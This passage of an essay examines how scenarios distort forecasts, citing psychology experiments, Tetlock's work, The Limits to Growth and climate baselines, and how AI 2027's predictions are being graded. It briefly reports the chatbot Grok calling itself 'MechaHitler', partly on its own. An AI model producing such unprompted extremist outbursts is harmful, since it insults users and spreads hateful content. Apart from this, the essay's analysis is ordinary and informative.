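The wording of a question can prevent many of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students about a health survey of men in British Columbia, and 65% gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When other students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, only 31% made this mistake. The rate was 25% among students who were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11% among those who did both. Someone judging *AI 2027* could similarly imagine 100 futures, count those in which China steals a leading AI model, and then count those in which it does so in February 2027.

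### Imagined events and missing branches

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even to people who have learned nothing new about it. In experiments that the psychologist John Carroll published in 1978, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election thought a Carter victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Carroll found a similar effect when people imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind. Scenario authors may spend a year imagining one future in detail, so they have good reason to suspect that this has made it seem more likely to them.

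People also overlook possibilities that nobody has written down. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in 1978 with fault trees, diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree covered the reasons a car might not start, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem, and ended with a branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to this last branch. Others saw a tree without three of the main branches. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to account fully for the missing causes.

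*AI 2027* leaves out every future in which the committee never meets, so its readers are in much the same position as the people who saw the shortened tree. The experiment suggests that adding a line for "something else" wouldn't help much, because the shortened tree had one. Readers would probably need to see some of the other futures spelled out.

### Tetlock's experts on Canada and Japan

But spelling out more futures can cause a different error, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found in a study of political forecasting and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The whole study collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014).

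Tetlock's best-known finding is that "foxes" forecast better than "hedgehogs". The Long Now Foundation (2007) describes hedgehogs as experts who confidently apply one grand theory to many subjects, and foxes as experts who distrust grand theories, forecast more cautiously, and change their minds when events contradict them. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post about Tetlock's book, adds that hedgehogs forecast worse in their own fields than outside them.

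Consultants often recommend scenario exercises to make people more open-minded, which might also improve their forecasts. Tetlock had experts imagine many possible futures for Canada, including its breakup, and for the Japanese economy. In one Canadian scenario, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta explores closer ties with the United States.

According to a summary of the chapter on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the scenario exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Tetlock's explanation was that the scenarios' vivid images and plausible plots make it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Experts raised the probability of each outcome when they thought about it, but didn't lower the others enough to compensate.

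Foxes who specialised in the country concerned erred most often, because they were willing to take odd scenarios seriously and knew enough to add convincing details. Hedgehogs dismissed the same scenarios, which in this case helped them avoid such errors.

The exercise also made forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This finding depends on how history turned out. Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995, and if they had accepted it, some of the experts who took secession more seriously would have looked wise. But a total of 158% is a mistake whatever happens, because someone who used those probabilities as prices would pay $1.58 for a set of bets certain to return exactly $1.

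Dividing every figure by 1.58 repairs the total but doesn't undo the damage. The individual figures here are invented:

| Outcome | Before the exercise | After the exercise | After dividing by 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 75% | 71% | 45% |
| Only Quebec leaves | 20% | 47% | 30% |
| Canada breaks up further | 5% | 40% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The expert in this example remained almost as confident that Canada would hold together, yet the probability of that outcome ends up at 45% instead of 75%. A better correction is to check the total, return to the scenarios, and consider which probabilities should be lowered to offset the increases in the others.

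Tetlock later helped to test training that included a warning about this error. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which about 1,600 volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. A random third received about 45 minutes of scenario training. It taught them to think of more possible futures and use decision trees, but also to avoid predicting too much change or giving competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Another third learned about probability, including how to start from similar past cases and average several estimates. The rest had no training.

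Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. A 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. These were the average scores of people who forecast alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
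| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across all the groups, forecasters given scenario training did slightly better than those given no training, and those given probability training did better still. The organisers dropped scenario training in the second year. Because the scenario course taught several things at once, it is unclear how much of its benefit came from the warning about totals. But the result suggests that people can learn to imagine more futures without making worse forecasts, provided they also learn to keep their probabilities consistent.

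### When stories make people less sure

Most people are too sure of their forecasts. The ranges they expect to contain the right answer 90% of the time usually contain it much less often. In theory, scenarios help by drawing attention to extreme outcomes that forecasters would otherwise leave outside their ranges.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, found some evidence that scenarios make people less certain of their estimates. MBA students gave ranges for figures connected with a strategic issue they had chosen, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker suggested that scenario planning uses one bias to counteract another, because vivid stories make extreme outcomes seem likelier than they should and so offset people's tendency to give those outcomes too little thought.

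This may also explain why Schoemaker and Tetlock got such different results from the same tendency. Someone who forecasts a profit of 8% to 12% has probably given too little probability to everything outside that range, so a story that makes a 3% profit seem realistic is useful. Tetlock's experts had to give each outcome a separate probability, and their totals were about right before the exercise but became wrong when they gave the unusual outcomes more probability.

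But wider ranges are an improvement only if they make the forecaster better calibrated, and a student could make a range too wide. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, note that Schoemaker had no control group. Some students might have widened their ranges simply because they were asked the same question twice.

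Schoemaker also found that the method can narrow people's ranges instead of widening them. According to a note to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, this may happen when people have to invent reasons for an extreme outcome and find their own reasons hard to believe. A forecaster who tries to imagine AI progress stopping for ten years, and comes up with only a weak story about a chip shortage, may end up surer than before that it won't stop, even though the story may be weak only because the forecaster knows little about chips.

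In a 1996 study, Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology students for forecasts five decades ahead, on subjects such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group who had used none, which was the opposite of Schoemaker's result. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because only Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects. A story about an unfamiliar subject may make people feel that they understand it.

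### Scenarios as advice to a forecaster

Forecasters often have past figures, such as weekly demand for a product, as well as scenarios. In 1987 Schnaars and Topol gave people such data along with optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios. The scenarios made them more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayim and Gönül studied scenarios as a way of passing on advice within organisations. They also found that scenarios increased confidence, even when people forecast a range instead of a single number.

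Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, showed 68 business students in Turkey graphs of demand for six phones and tablets over 20 weeks. The researchers had generated the figures so that demand for every product varied randomly around an average of 125 units with no trend, so 125 was always the best forecast for the next week.

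Some students saw only the graphs, while others also read a mildly or strongly optimistic scenario and an equally pessimistic one. Each student forecast demand and gave the chance that the true figure would be within 5% of the forecast. From these answers, the researchers worked out the standard deviation the student seemed to expect, which is a measure of how far demand typically strays from its average:

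| What students received | Average error of the forecast | Standard deviation implied for steadier products (true value 12.5) | Standard deviation implied for more variable products (true value 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 16.9 units | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Graphs and mild scenarios | 24.3 units | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Graphs and strong scenarios | 23.4 units | 5.4 | 5.3 |

The scenarios increased the average error by about 40%. An ordinary forecasting program, using only the past figures, had an average error of 10.7 units. The students were far too confident in every group, and reading about extreme outcomes did not significantly change this. They hardly seemed to notice that some products varied twice as much as others.

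Goodwin and colleagues think the students favoured whichever scenario agreed with the latest week's demand. Suppose demand had just jumped to 150. The jump was random, but people tend to read such jumps as the start of a trend. The optimistic scenario gave the students a reason for the trend, so they paid less attention to the pessimistic one. Someone reading a set of AI scenarios might likewise find the scenario of fast progress convincing because a major new model has just come out.

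### One story or several

In all these experiments except Tetlock's work and the Istanbul questionnaire, the forecasters were students or other volunteers with little at stake. Phadnis and colleagues worked with transport executives and government planners who were advising real American agencies on what to build over the next 30 years. Each expert said yes or no to projects such as ports and railway lines, and stated how confident they were. Each then read one of several scenarios and spent the morning discussing it with others who had read the same one. In the afternoon, the groups met to watch videos of all the scenarios and explain their choices to each other.

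After the morning session, the experts had become more favourable to projects that would be useful in their own scenario and less favourable to those that wouldn't. A single story had influenced them as it had Carroll's subjects, even though they knew their field and the story was presented as one of several.

By the end of the day, the experts had changed many of their judgements, but their overall confidence was about the same:

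| Host | Judgements compared | Changed by the end of the day | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 343 | 55% | No significant change |
| Ocean port | 285 | 69% | Average of 0.811 before, 0.814 after |

The experts also came to prefer more flexible ways of making an investment, which is a sensible response to several possible futures and doesn't require deciding which is most likely. These studies had no control group either, so a day of conversation with well-informed colleagues might have changed many of the same judgements without any scenarios.

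Using several scenarios therefore seems safer than using one, but only if people consider each one seriously. The transport experts had to listen to colleagues who had spent the morning on a different scenario, whereas Goodwin's students had two short texts and could ignore one. Kuhn and Sniezek's students became more confident whether they used one scenario or several, so using more scenarios isn't enough by itself.

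The evidence comparing reading scenarios with writing them is weaker, because the studies also differed in their subjects, participants and questions. People who invent their own stories have to think harder about causes, which may have helped Schoemaker's students. But Tetlock's experts also worked out their own stories, and the best informed of them did worst. Writing also exposes people to the problem in Schoemaker's note, that a weak story makes an outcome seem less likely than it is. Both writers and readers can guard against Tetlock's error by recording a probability for each outcome before they start and checking the total afterwards, though few readers of online stories do this.

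### What readers and investors did with AI scenarios

*AI 2027* reached far more people than any of these experiments. In the first few weeks, almost a million people visited its website, by the team's count, and 166,000 watched an interview about it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. A YouTube video about the story later got millions of views. Lifland told AXRP that the response was in about the top tenth of what the team had thought possible.

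These numbers measure how much attention the story got, but a visitor might have believed it, laughed at it or left after a paragraph. Lifland thought that many readers came to take the possibility of very fast progress more seriously, as the team had hoped, although some fixed on the exact year 2027. Lifland also thought that people who entered AI safety because of the story probably had a clearer idea of the danger than those who came to it in other ways. These impressions are useful, but people persuaded by a story are more likely to contact its authors than people who forgot it.

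The *AI 2027* team chose to write a scenario partly because, as Lifland put it, a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. The Poland scenario felt that way to the forecasters in Istanbul. Readers may be right to change their forecasts after reading *AI 2027* if it describes a mechanism they hadn't considered, such as AI that speeds up AI research. Being able to picture the leaked memo and the 6–4 vote easily is a much weaker reason. Lifland was disappointed that few good alternative scenarios followed. More of them would have given readers something to compare *AI 2027* with, as the transport experts had in the afternoon.

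Investors' reactions are easier to measure but still hard to interpret. In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a scenario in which AI does so much office work that the economy goes into crisis. Journalists linked it to a fall in share prices soon afterwards. Other news also moves prices, so the timing alone can't show how much of the fall the scenario caused.

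Even if the scenario did cause the fall, investors need not have thought it likely. Suppose a share is worth $50 if the crisis happens and $100 if it doesn't. An investor who gives the crisis a 2% chance will value the share at $99. If reading the scenario raises that estimate to 4%, the value drops to $98. A 1% fall across a whole market makes headlines, yet this investor still thinks there is a 96% chance that the crisis won't happen. Another investor might dismiss the scenario but sell anyway, expecting others to panic. The same fall in price could come from a small change in belief among many investors, a large change among a few, or traders' guesses about what others will do.

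A survey could separate the effect of the story from the effect of its arguments more directly. Researchers could ask people for the probability of an AI-driven crisis by 2028, give half of them the story and the other half the same arguments as a plain essay, and then ask again. If the story's readers changed their estimates more, the difference would come from the storytelling. Asking everyone once more a month later would show whether the change had lasted.

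## How earlier long-range scenarios turned out

It can take decades to find out whether a scenario was right, but some are now old enough to check. In 1967 Herman Kahn, who had brought scenarios into military planning, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. Alongside political scenarios, the book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century.

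### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant "Not Yet". About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

This rule could be lenient. An item passed if four judges gave it a 1 and four gave it a 3, even though half the panel thought it hadn't happened. But the futurist Andy Hines, who marked the same list alone, got a similar result. He judged that 49% of the innovations had clearly arrived by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

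The judges gave their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. The four worst were two forecasts about human hibernation, one about mining by nuclear explosion, and one about cheap missile defence. Albright sorted the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, while no other field, including health, defence and aerospace, did better than 50%.

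Albright's explanation is that computers and communication were already improving steadily and getting cheaper in 1967. Falling costs also let more people experiment with the technology, which helped keep the trend going. This is plausible, but other fields had been advancing quickly too. The economist John Kay points out that anyone who projected past progress in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened. A forecaster in 1967 therefore needed to know which trends would last, and that is much easier to tell in hindsight.

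Some of the failures, those rated "Not Yet," were errors of timing. Others were errors about mechanism. Kay notes that automated grocery stores became technically feasible but that people didn't want them, so a forecast could be right about the engineering and wrong about how people would shop. The list can't contain errors about which developments would come first, because every item had the same deadline.

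The political scenarios were riskier. Patheos' *What will life be like . . . in the year 2000?* describes one in which East Germany prospers moderately and appeals to young West Germans as the true heir to Prussian discipline. East Germany ceased to exist in 1990, so this scenario can't come true even at a later date.

AI forecasts that extend trends in computing power or the cost of running a model resemble the successful part of the list. Most of the later events in *AI 2027*, such as the robot factories and the treaty, also depend on what governments and customers want, so the 80% figure is no reason to trust the forecasts of them.

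### Why a score is hard to interpret

Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, inferred their confidence from a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought each of the main hundred was more than 83% likely, they should have expected at least 83 of them to happen. They were very overconfident if they meant these odds literally.

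Muehlhauser, who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for long-range forecasts to learn from and reported mostly obstacles in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). One obstacle was vague wording. A 1964 forecast expected a central data storage facility with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet met this description in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is much easier to score.

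Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, or only words such as "likely", so nobody can check their calibration. There is rarely a simple baseline to compare their forecasts with, which makes it hard to tell whether a correct forecast took skill. For example, it takes no skill to predict correctly that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in his study of political experts by giving them fixed sets of answers to choose from, so he knew how often random guesses would be right.

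Selective examples make the record even harder to judge. Muehlhauser found that people who believe in long-range forecasting usually list a few old predictions that look prescient, while sceptics list a few that failed badly. Neither list shows how often forecasters are right.

To get a fairer sample, Muehlhauser commissioned a study of whole documents. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. Of those, 35% succeeded. *The Year 2000* did about as well as the rest, with 12 successes out of 32. Some forecasts were hard to interpret. One from 1964 was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942, so the checkers suspected they were misreading it.

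The study also compared methods and time spans:

| Group of forecasts | Number verified | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extended numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Used computer or mathematical models | 109 | 38% |
| Used games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asked experts | 61 | 16% |
| Looked ten years ahead | 47 | 34% |
| Looked more than 20 years ahead | 260 | 36% |

Scenario forecasts did worse than trend forecasts, but they also covered harder subjects. More than half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, and only 18% of economic forecasts succeeded, the lowest rate for any subject. All 80 trend forecasts came from three documents. The table is therefore only weak evidence that the method itself made the difference.

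Mullins allowed an error of 30% of the time span, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Because the margin grows with the time span, the last two rows don't show that distant events are as easy to predict as near ones. By the same standard, a 2025 forecast that AI would automate coding in 2027 would have to be right to within about seven months, while a forecast of 2045 could be off by six years.

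### The runs of The Limits to Growth

In the best-known scenario in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), growth continues into the early decades of the 21st century and collapse comes around mid-century. Critics have often claimed that the book predicted the collapse of civilisation by 2000. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) showed that this claim was false, and found it in journals, textbooks and even a United Nations report.

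For the book, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model called World3. In the model, population and industry grow exponentially, because more people have more children and more factories produce the means to build still more factories. Both use up resources and farmland and cause pollution, some of which does harm only decades later. The team ran the model with different assumptions to get 12 scenarios, or runs.

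The "standard run" in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) assumes that the relationships of 1900–1970 continue. As resources become scarce, industry has to put more of its capital into extracting them, which leaves less for farming and new factories, and eventually the population falls. Turner compared three of the 1972 runs with data for 1970–2000, and the standard run fitted best. Its figures for 2000 were within about 5% of the data for food per person and within 15% for industrial output per person. A run with much better technology overestimated both food and services.

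The standard run's population forecast was also about right, but only because two errors cancelled out. Real birth and death rates were both lower than in the model. Comparing only the population totals would not have revealed these errors.

### Why several runs fit the same data

Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, repeated the comparison with newer data and the 2004 version of World3. She counted how often each of four runs was the closest match on ten variables, and gave every run a point when several tied:

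| Run | Added assumption | Outcome | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | None | Collapse as resources run out | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Also exceptionally fast innovation | Decline, but no collapse | 7 |
| Stabilized world | Also new values and policies | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

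On the model's measure of human welfare, all four runs were within 4% of the real figure, although one ends in stability and two end in collapse. The runs barely differ before about 2020, so the data couldn't show which outcome to expect.

The original model's treatment of resources helps explain why. Extraction takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half the resources are gone, then the share rises steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter remain. Suppose one world starts with 100 units of resources and another with 200. After each has used 40 units, they have 60% and 80% left, and extraction takes 5% of capital in both. Nobody could tell these worlds apart by looking at their factories or harvests. After each has used 75 units, the first has a quarter left and uses 60% of its capital for extraction, while the second still uses 5%.

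Herrington called the close fit a testament to the original team's work. The fit shows that the model reproduces several decades of growth, but this is weak evidence for the collapse, which depends on parts of the model that had barely affected its output by then.

Refitting the model doesn't solve this problem. In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) adjusted the model's settings to match 50 years of data, reducing the average error by 18%. The new run collapses between 2024 and 2030 because resources run out. But before the adjustment, the run that ends in depletion and the run that ends in pollution had fitted the data almost equally well, with errors of 0.33 and 0.35. The better fit also relies on a less believable setting, which implies a labour force equal to 102% of the working-age population.

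Nebel and colleagues warn that readers can't rely on the timing of the peak, and earlier estimates support the warning. Turner's later paper, *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014), put the start of the standard run's collapse at about 2015, with a sharp fall in industrial output per person. Death rates would rise from 2020, and the population would shrink after about 2030. The economist John Quiggin (2015), in a blog post with the same title, called this "a pretty big call", since 2015 was only months away when the paper appeared. In 2023 Nebel and colleagues saw slower growth in industrial production but still no turning point. The newest update, Berndt Warm's guest post *A New Calculation of Global Trends* (2026), puts the industrial peak at about the present and the start of population decline at around 2030.

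The world's death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964, when World3 had predicted it would rise. But the cause was Covid-19, and World3 does not include pandemics. The model also predicted that industrial output would fall first, which it did not. Checking only the date would therefore overstate the model's accuracy.

Agreement among the runs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they share most of their equations. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that the model's design makes every growth-based path end in collapse, whether the economy is capitalist or socialist. If so, rerunning the model with different settings doesn't test that conclusion.

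AI forecasts have the same difficulty with curves that separate late. In the *AI 2027* timelines model, three doublings take 13.5 months if the doubling time is constant and 12.2 months if it keeps shrinking. A single unusually good model, or a delayed release, could hide that difference. After ten doublings, the two curves are 16 months apart. A good match in the first year is therefore weak evidence of which curve AI is following, and even weaker evidence of what happens once AI does most of the research.

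### Did emissions scenarios run high?

Climate scenarios are easier to check than World3 because researchers can divide emissions into four factors:

CO₂ = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × CO₂ per unit of energy.

Suppose a scenario projects that population will grow by 10% and income per person by 30%, while energy use per unit of income falls by 10% and emissions per unit of energy stay the same. Emissions then rise by about 29% (1.1 × 1.3 × 0.9). If income per person grows by only 20%, they rise by about 19%. Checking each factor separately shows where the forecast went wrong and reveals errors that cancel out, as those in the birth and death rates did in World3.

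Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, compared the IPCC's baseline scenarios with data from 2005 to 2017. Emissions and economic growth had been lower than projected. They argued that growth was unlikely to catch up with the scenarios before mid-century. They expected ageing populations and debt to keep it slow, but called this only a hypothesis.

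The baselines were also higher than the International Energy Agency's (IEA) projections to 2040. The main difference was that the IEA expected much less coal. Slow growth couldn't explain the gap, because the IEA's economic assumptions were similar.

These are different kinds of error. If the economy grows more slowly than expected but otherwise develops as projected, emissions reach the projected level later, and moving the dates back would correct the forecast. If the world turns away from coal, emissions may never reach that level, because the scenario was wrong about what drives them. The baselines are smooth curves rather than sequences of events, so they offer little chance to check whether a scenario got the order of events right.

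The most heated argument is about RCP8.5, the highest of the main scenarios in the IPCC's 2013–14 assessment, named for its 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre in 2100. Pielke (2020) notes in *IPCC baseline scenarios over-project CO2 emissions and economic growth* that a commentary in *Nature* had found real emissions diverging substantially from such scenarios, which researchers often treated as business as usual. Matthew Burgess told CU Boulder (2020) that policymakers "should be using the most realistic scenarios possible".

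That is good advice for someone estimating the likely damage from climate change, but an engineer checking whether a dam would survive an extreme case can legitimately use RCP8.5, even if it is very unlikely. The mistake is to present results from the extreme case as what will happen if nothing changes. Readers made a similar mistake when they took the modal year of *AI 2027* for a firm prediction.

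A baseline also assumes no new climate policies. If governments adopt some and emissions fall below it, the forecast hasn't failed, because its condition didn't hold. The AI Futures Project's dates similarly assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If automated coding arrives late, people will need to know whether a government stepped in, chips ran short or research proved harder than expected. Only the last two would count against the forecast. Forecasters can help identify the cause by publishing separate figures for computing power, software progress and AI's help with research, as the climate researchers did for income and energy.

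## AI scenarios checked against events

AI scenarios have much shorter track records than *The Year 2000* or World3, but AI has changed so fast that graders can already check some of them. Daniel Kokotajlo published one of the earliest, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It has a chapter for each year from 2022 to 2026.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

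For *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a volunteer marked the predictions for the first three years. This took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Kokotajlo's co-author Lifland commented on the first set of scores, and the volunteer then changed several:

| Chapter | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

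Of Kokotajlo's 35 predictions, 19 were fully right, but the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The volunteer also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to base it on). Every prediction that failed was rated at least 3.

One of the best predictions was that AI companies would earn enough in 2023 to recoup their training costs within a year or so. Another was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A commenter pointed out that Grok-2, trained that year, used about 3 × 10²⁵.

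The later chapters did well too. Collier interviews Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), and the two go through the story year by year. For 2025, Kokotajlo had expected companies to focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run for longer, write notes to themselves and check each other's work. Companies now sell reasoning models and teams of agents that work much like this. In the story, the AI assistant arrives in 2026, which both of them counted as correct.

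Kokotajlo's story dated some events too late and at least one too early. Astral Codex Ten lists two that came earlier than in the story. America restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in late 2022 rather than 2025. But Kokotajlo had also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, and they came too late to do so.

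Kokotajlo was also wrong about some causes. He correctly predicted good agents and the year they would arrive, but in the story companies get them by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy. In reality, companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. Kokotajlo told Collier that games now look like a poor choice because processing video is expensive and brings in little revenue.

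Kokotajlo's biggest miss was his forecast that AI-driven persuasion and censorship would split the internet by 2026, with liberals and conservatives using separate technology. Some people did move to politically friendlier sites, but AI had little to do with it. He accepts that the forecast was probably wrong, but adds that a successful propaganda campaign might be hard to detect from outside.

Graders can disagree even about a simple claim. Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. The volunteer listed this among the most impressive predictions, while Collier listed it among those that didn't come true. Both verdicts are defensible because "substantially" is vague.

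### Turning a delay into a new date

*AI 2027* has many more numbers than the 2021 story, so its authors could grade it more systematically. In Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, they compared its figures for 2025 with what had happened and estimated a pace of progress, the speed of real events as a fraction of the speed in the scenario. The AI Futures Project describes the method in four steps:

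1. Write a detailed, concrete scenario.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the scenario or heading somewhere else. If they are following it, estimate how fast.
4. Speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

In the February 2026 grading, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario was published in April 2025, and its takeoff starts about 21 months later, in early 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would start after about 32 months (21 / 0.65), in late 2027. The scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At the slower pace, this would take about 49 months (32 / 0.65), until mid-2029.

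Lifland and Kokotajlo thought even these dates were too early, because they expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly in future. When they included this slowdown in their model, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The method assumes that one ratio fits everything, but the categories in the February grading differed widely:

| Category | In *AI 2027* | What happened | Result |
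|---|---|---|---|
| Coding test (SWE-bench Verified) | A rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| 80% time horizon | The path of a typical model run with *AI 2027*'s dates | 1.04 times the pace | On pace |
| Leading company's revenue | $18 billion a year | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Behind |
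| AI's help with software research | Growth from the team's original estimate | Roughly where the team had thought it started | Behind |
| Computing power | Growth in chips and in the largest training run | Similar growth in chips, but probably no much larger training run | Mostly on pace |

The time-horizon result depends on which curve the grader uses. Comparing the same measurements with the mistaken curve that the team originally put on its website gives a pace of 0.66 instead of 1.04.

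The result for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up research, is also hard to interpret because the team revised its estimate of the starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it originally thought AI made research 1.2 times as fast in April 2025 and would make it 1.4 times as fast by December. It now thinks the true figures were 1.0 and 1.2. Uplift grew by as much as expected, but by December it had only reached the level originally estimated for April. A pace calculated from the original schedule would therefore be close to zero, and using it to stretch the remaining dates would make little sense.

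### What the average depends on

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the categories and got between 58% and 66%, depending on whether they used the mean or the median. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Averaging by category keeps those seven from counting for nearly half of the result.

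The choice moves the start of the takeoff by 11 months, even though the 15 comparisons are the same. At 58%, the 21 months become 36, and the takeoff starts in April 2028. At 84%, they become 25, and it starts in May 2027.

The team had a good reason to average by category, because it was mainly uncertain about how capable an AI built with a given amount of computing power would be, and one can learn little about that by counting chips. Averaging this way also made the team's own scenario look less accurate.

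The February grading also covered predictions without numbers, and the authors judged most of these to be on pace. They gave themselves credit for predicting unreliable AI agents that could book a trip but struggled to attract users. They found a possible counterexample to their prediction that AI models would stop producing shocking outbursts that users had not encouraged. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly in response to users and partly on its own.

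The most important of these errors was the size of the leading company's lead over its rivals. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead at zero to two months, instead of the story's three to nine. The smaller lead hardly affects the dates but makes the slowdown ending less likely, so the story could be right about timing and still wrong about what happens when its endings diverge.

### The August regrade and the missing chapter

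In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues revised their estimate of the pace to roughly 70–90%. Applied to the same 21 months, that range implies that the takeoff would start between March and October 2027. Using 75% as a single figure, the team calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The rise from 65% in February to 75% came partly from new events and partly from a new selection of predictions. The team removed the old forecasts for mid-2025 test scores and late-2025 computing power, and left out the Chinese company's computing budget because there was too little data on it. Dropping the coding test, where progress was slow, raises the average, while dropping computing forecasts that were on pace may lower it. Replacing old predictions with newer ones is reasonable, but it means the rise isn't a clean measurement of AI speeding up.

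The prediction about public concern had the worst result in August. *AI 2027* predicts that more Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem, but the survey the team used showed no increase. A commenter argued that this shouldn't count towards a forecast of dates, because AI doesn't improve any faster when the public notices it. One author replied that the team perhaps should have left it out, which would have given earlier dates. Lifland and colleagues also wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. Another commenter trusted the survey more than their impression, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it.

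AI Futures Project thought that the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had turned out very accurate, but that the next one, "China Wakes Up", had not. In that chapter, the Chinese government merges its AI projects and makes a large effort to get more chips. The team concluded that outsiders would probably have heard if this had happened.

Some of the chapter's details held up better. The estimate that China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power still seemed reasonable. In the story, the best Chinese models are about six months behind OpenBrain's, and the team cited an analysis that put the real gap at about seven. A copy of the update on a forum gives four months instead.

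By the team's own method, an event that hasn't happened on schedule may only be late. The chapter is set about 15 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, that becomes 20 months, or December 2026, and at 65% it becomes 23 months, or March 2027. If China still hasn't merged its projects by the middle of 2027, slower progress won't explain the delay well, and the scenario was probably wrong about how the Chinese government reacts.

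### Revenue, value and time horizons at the end of 2026

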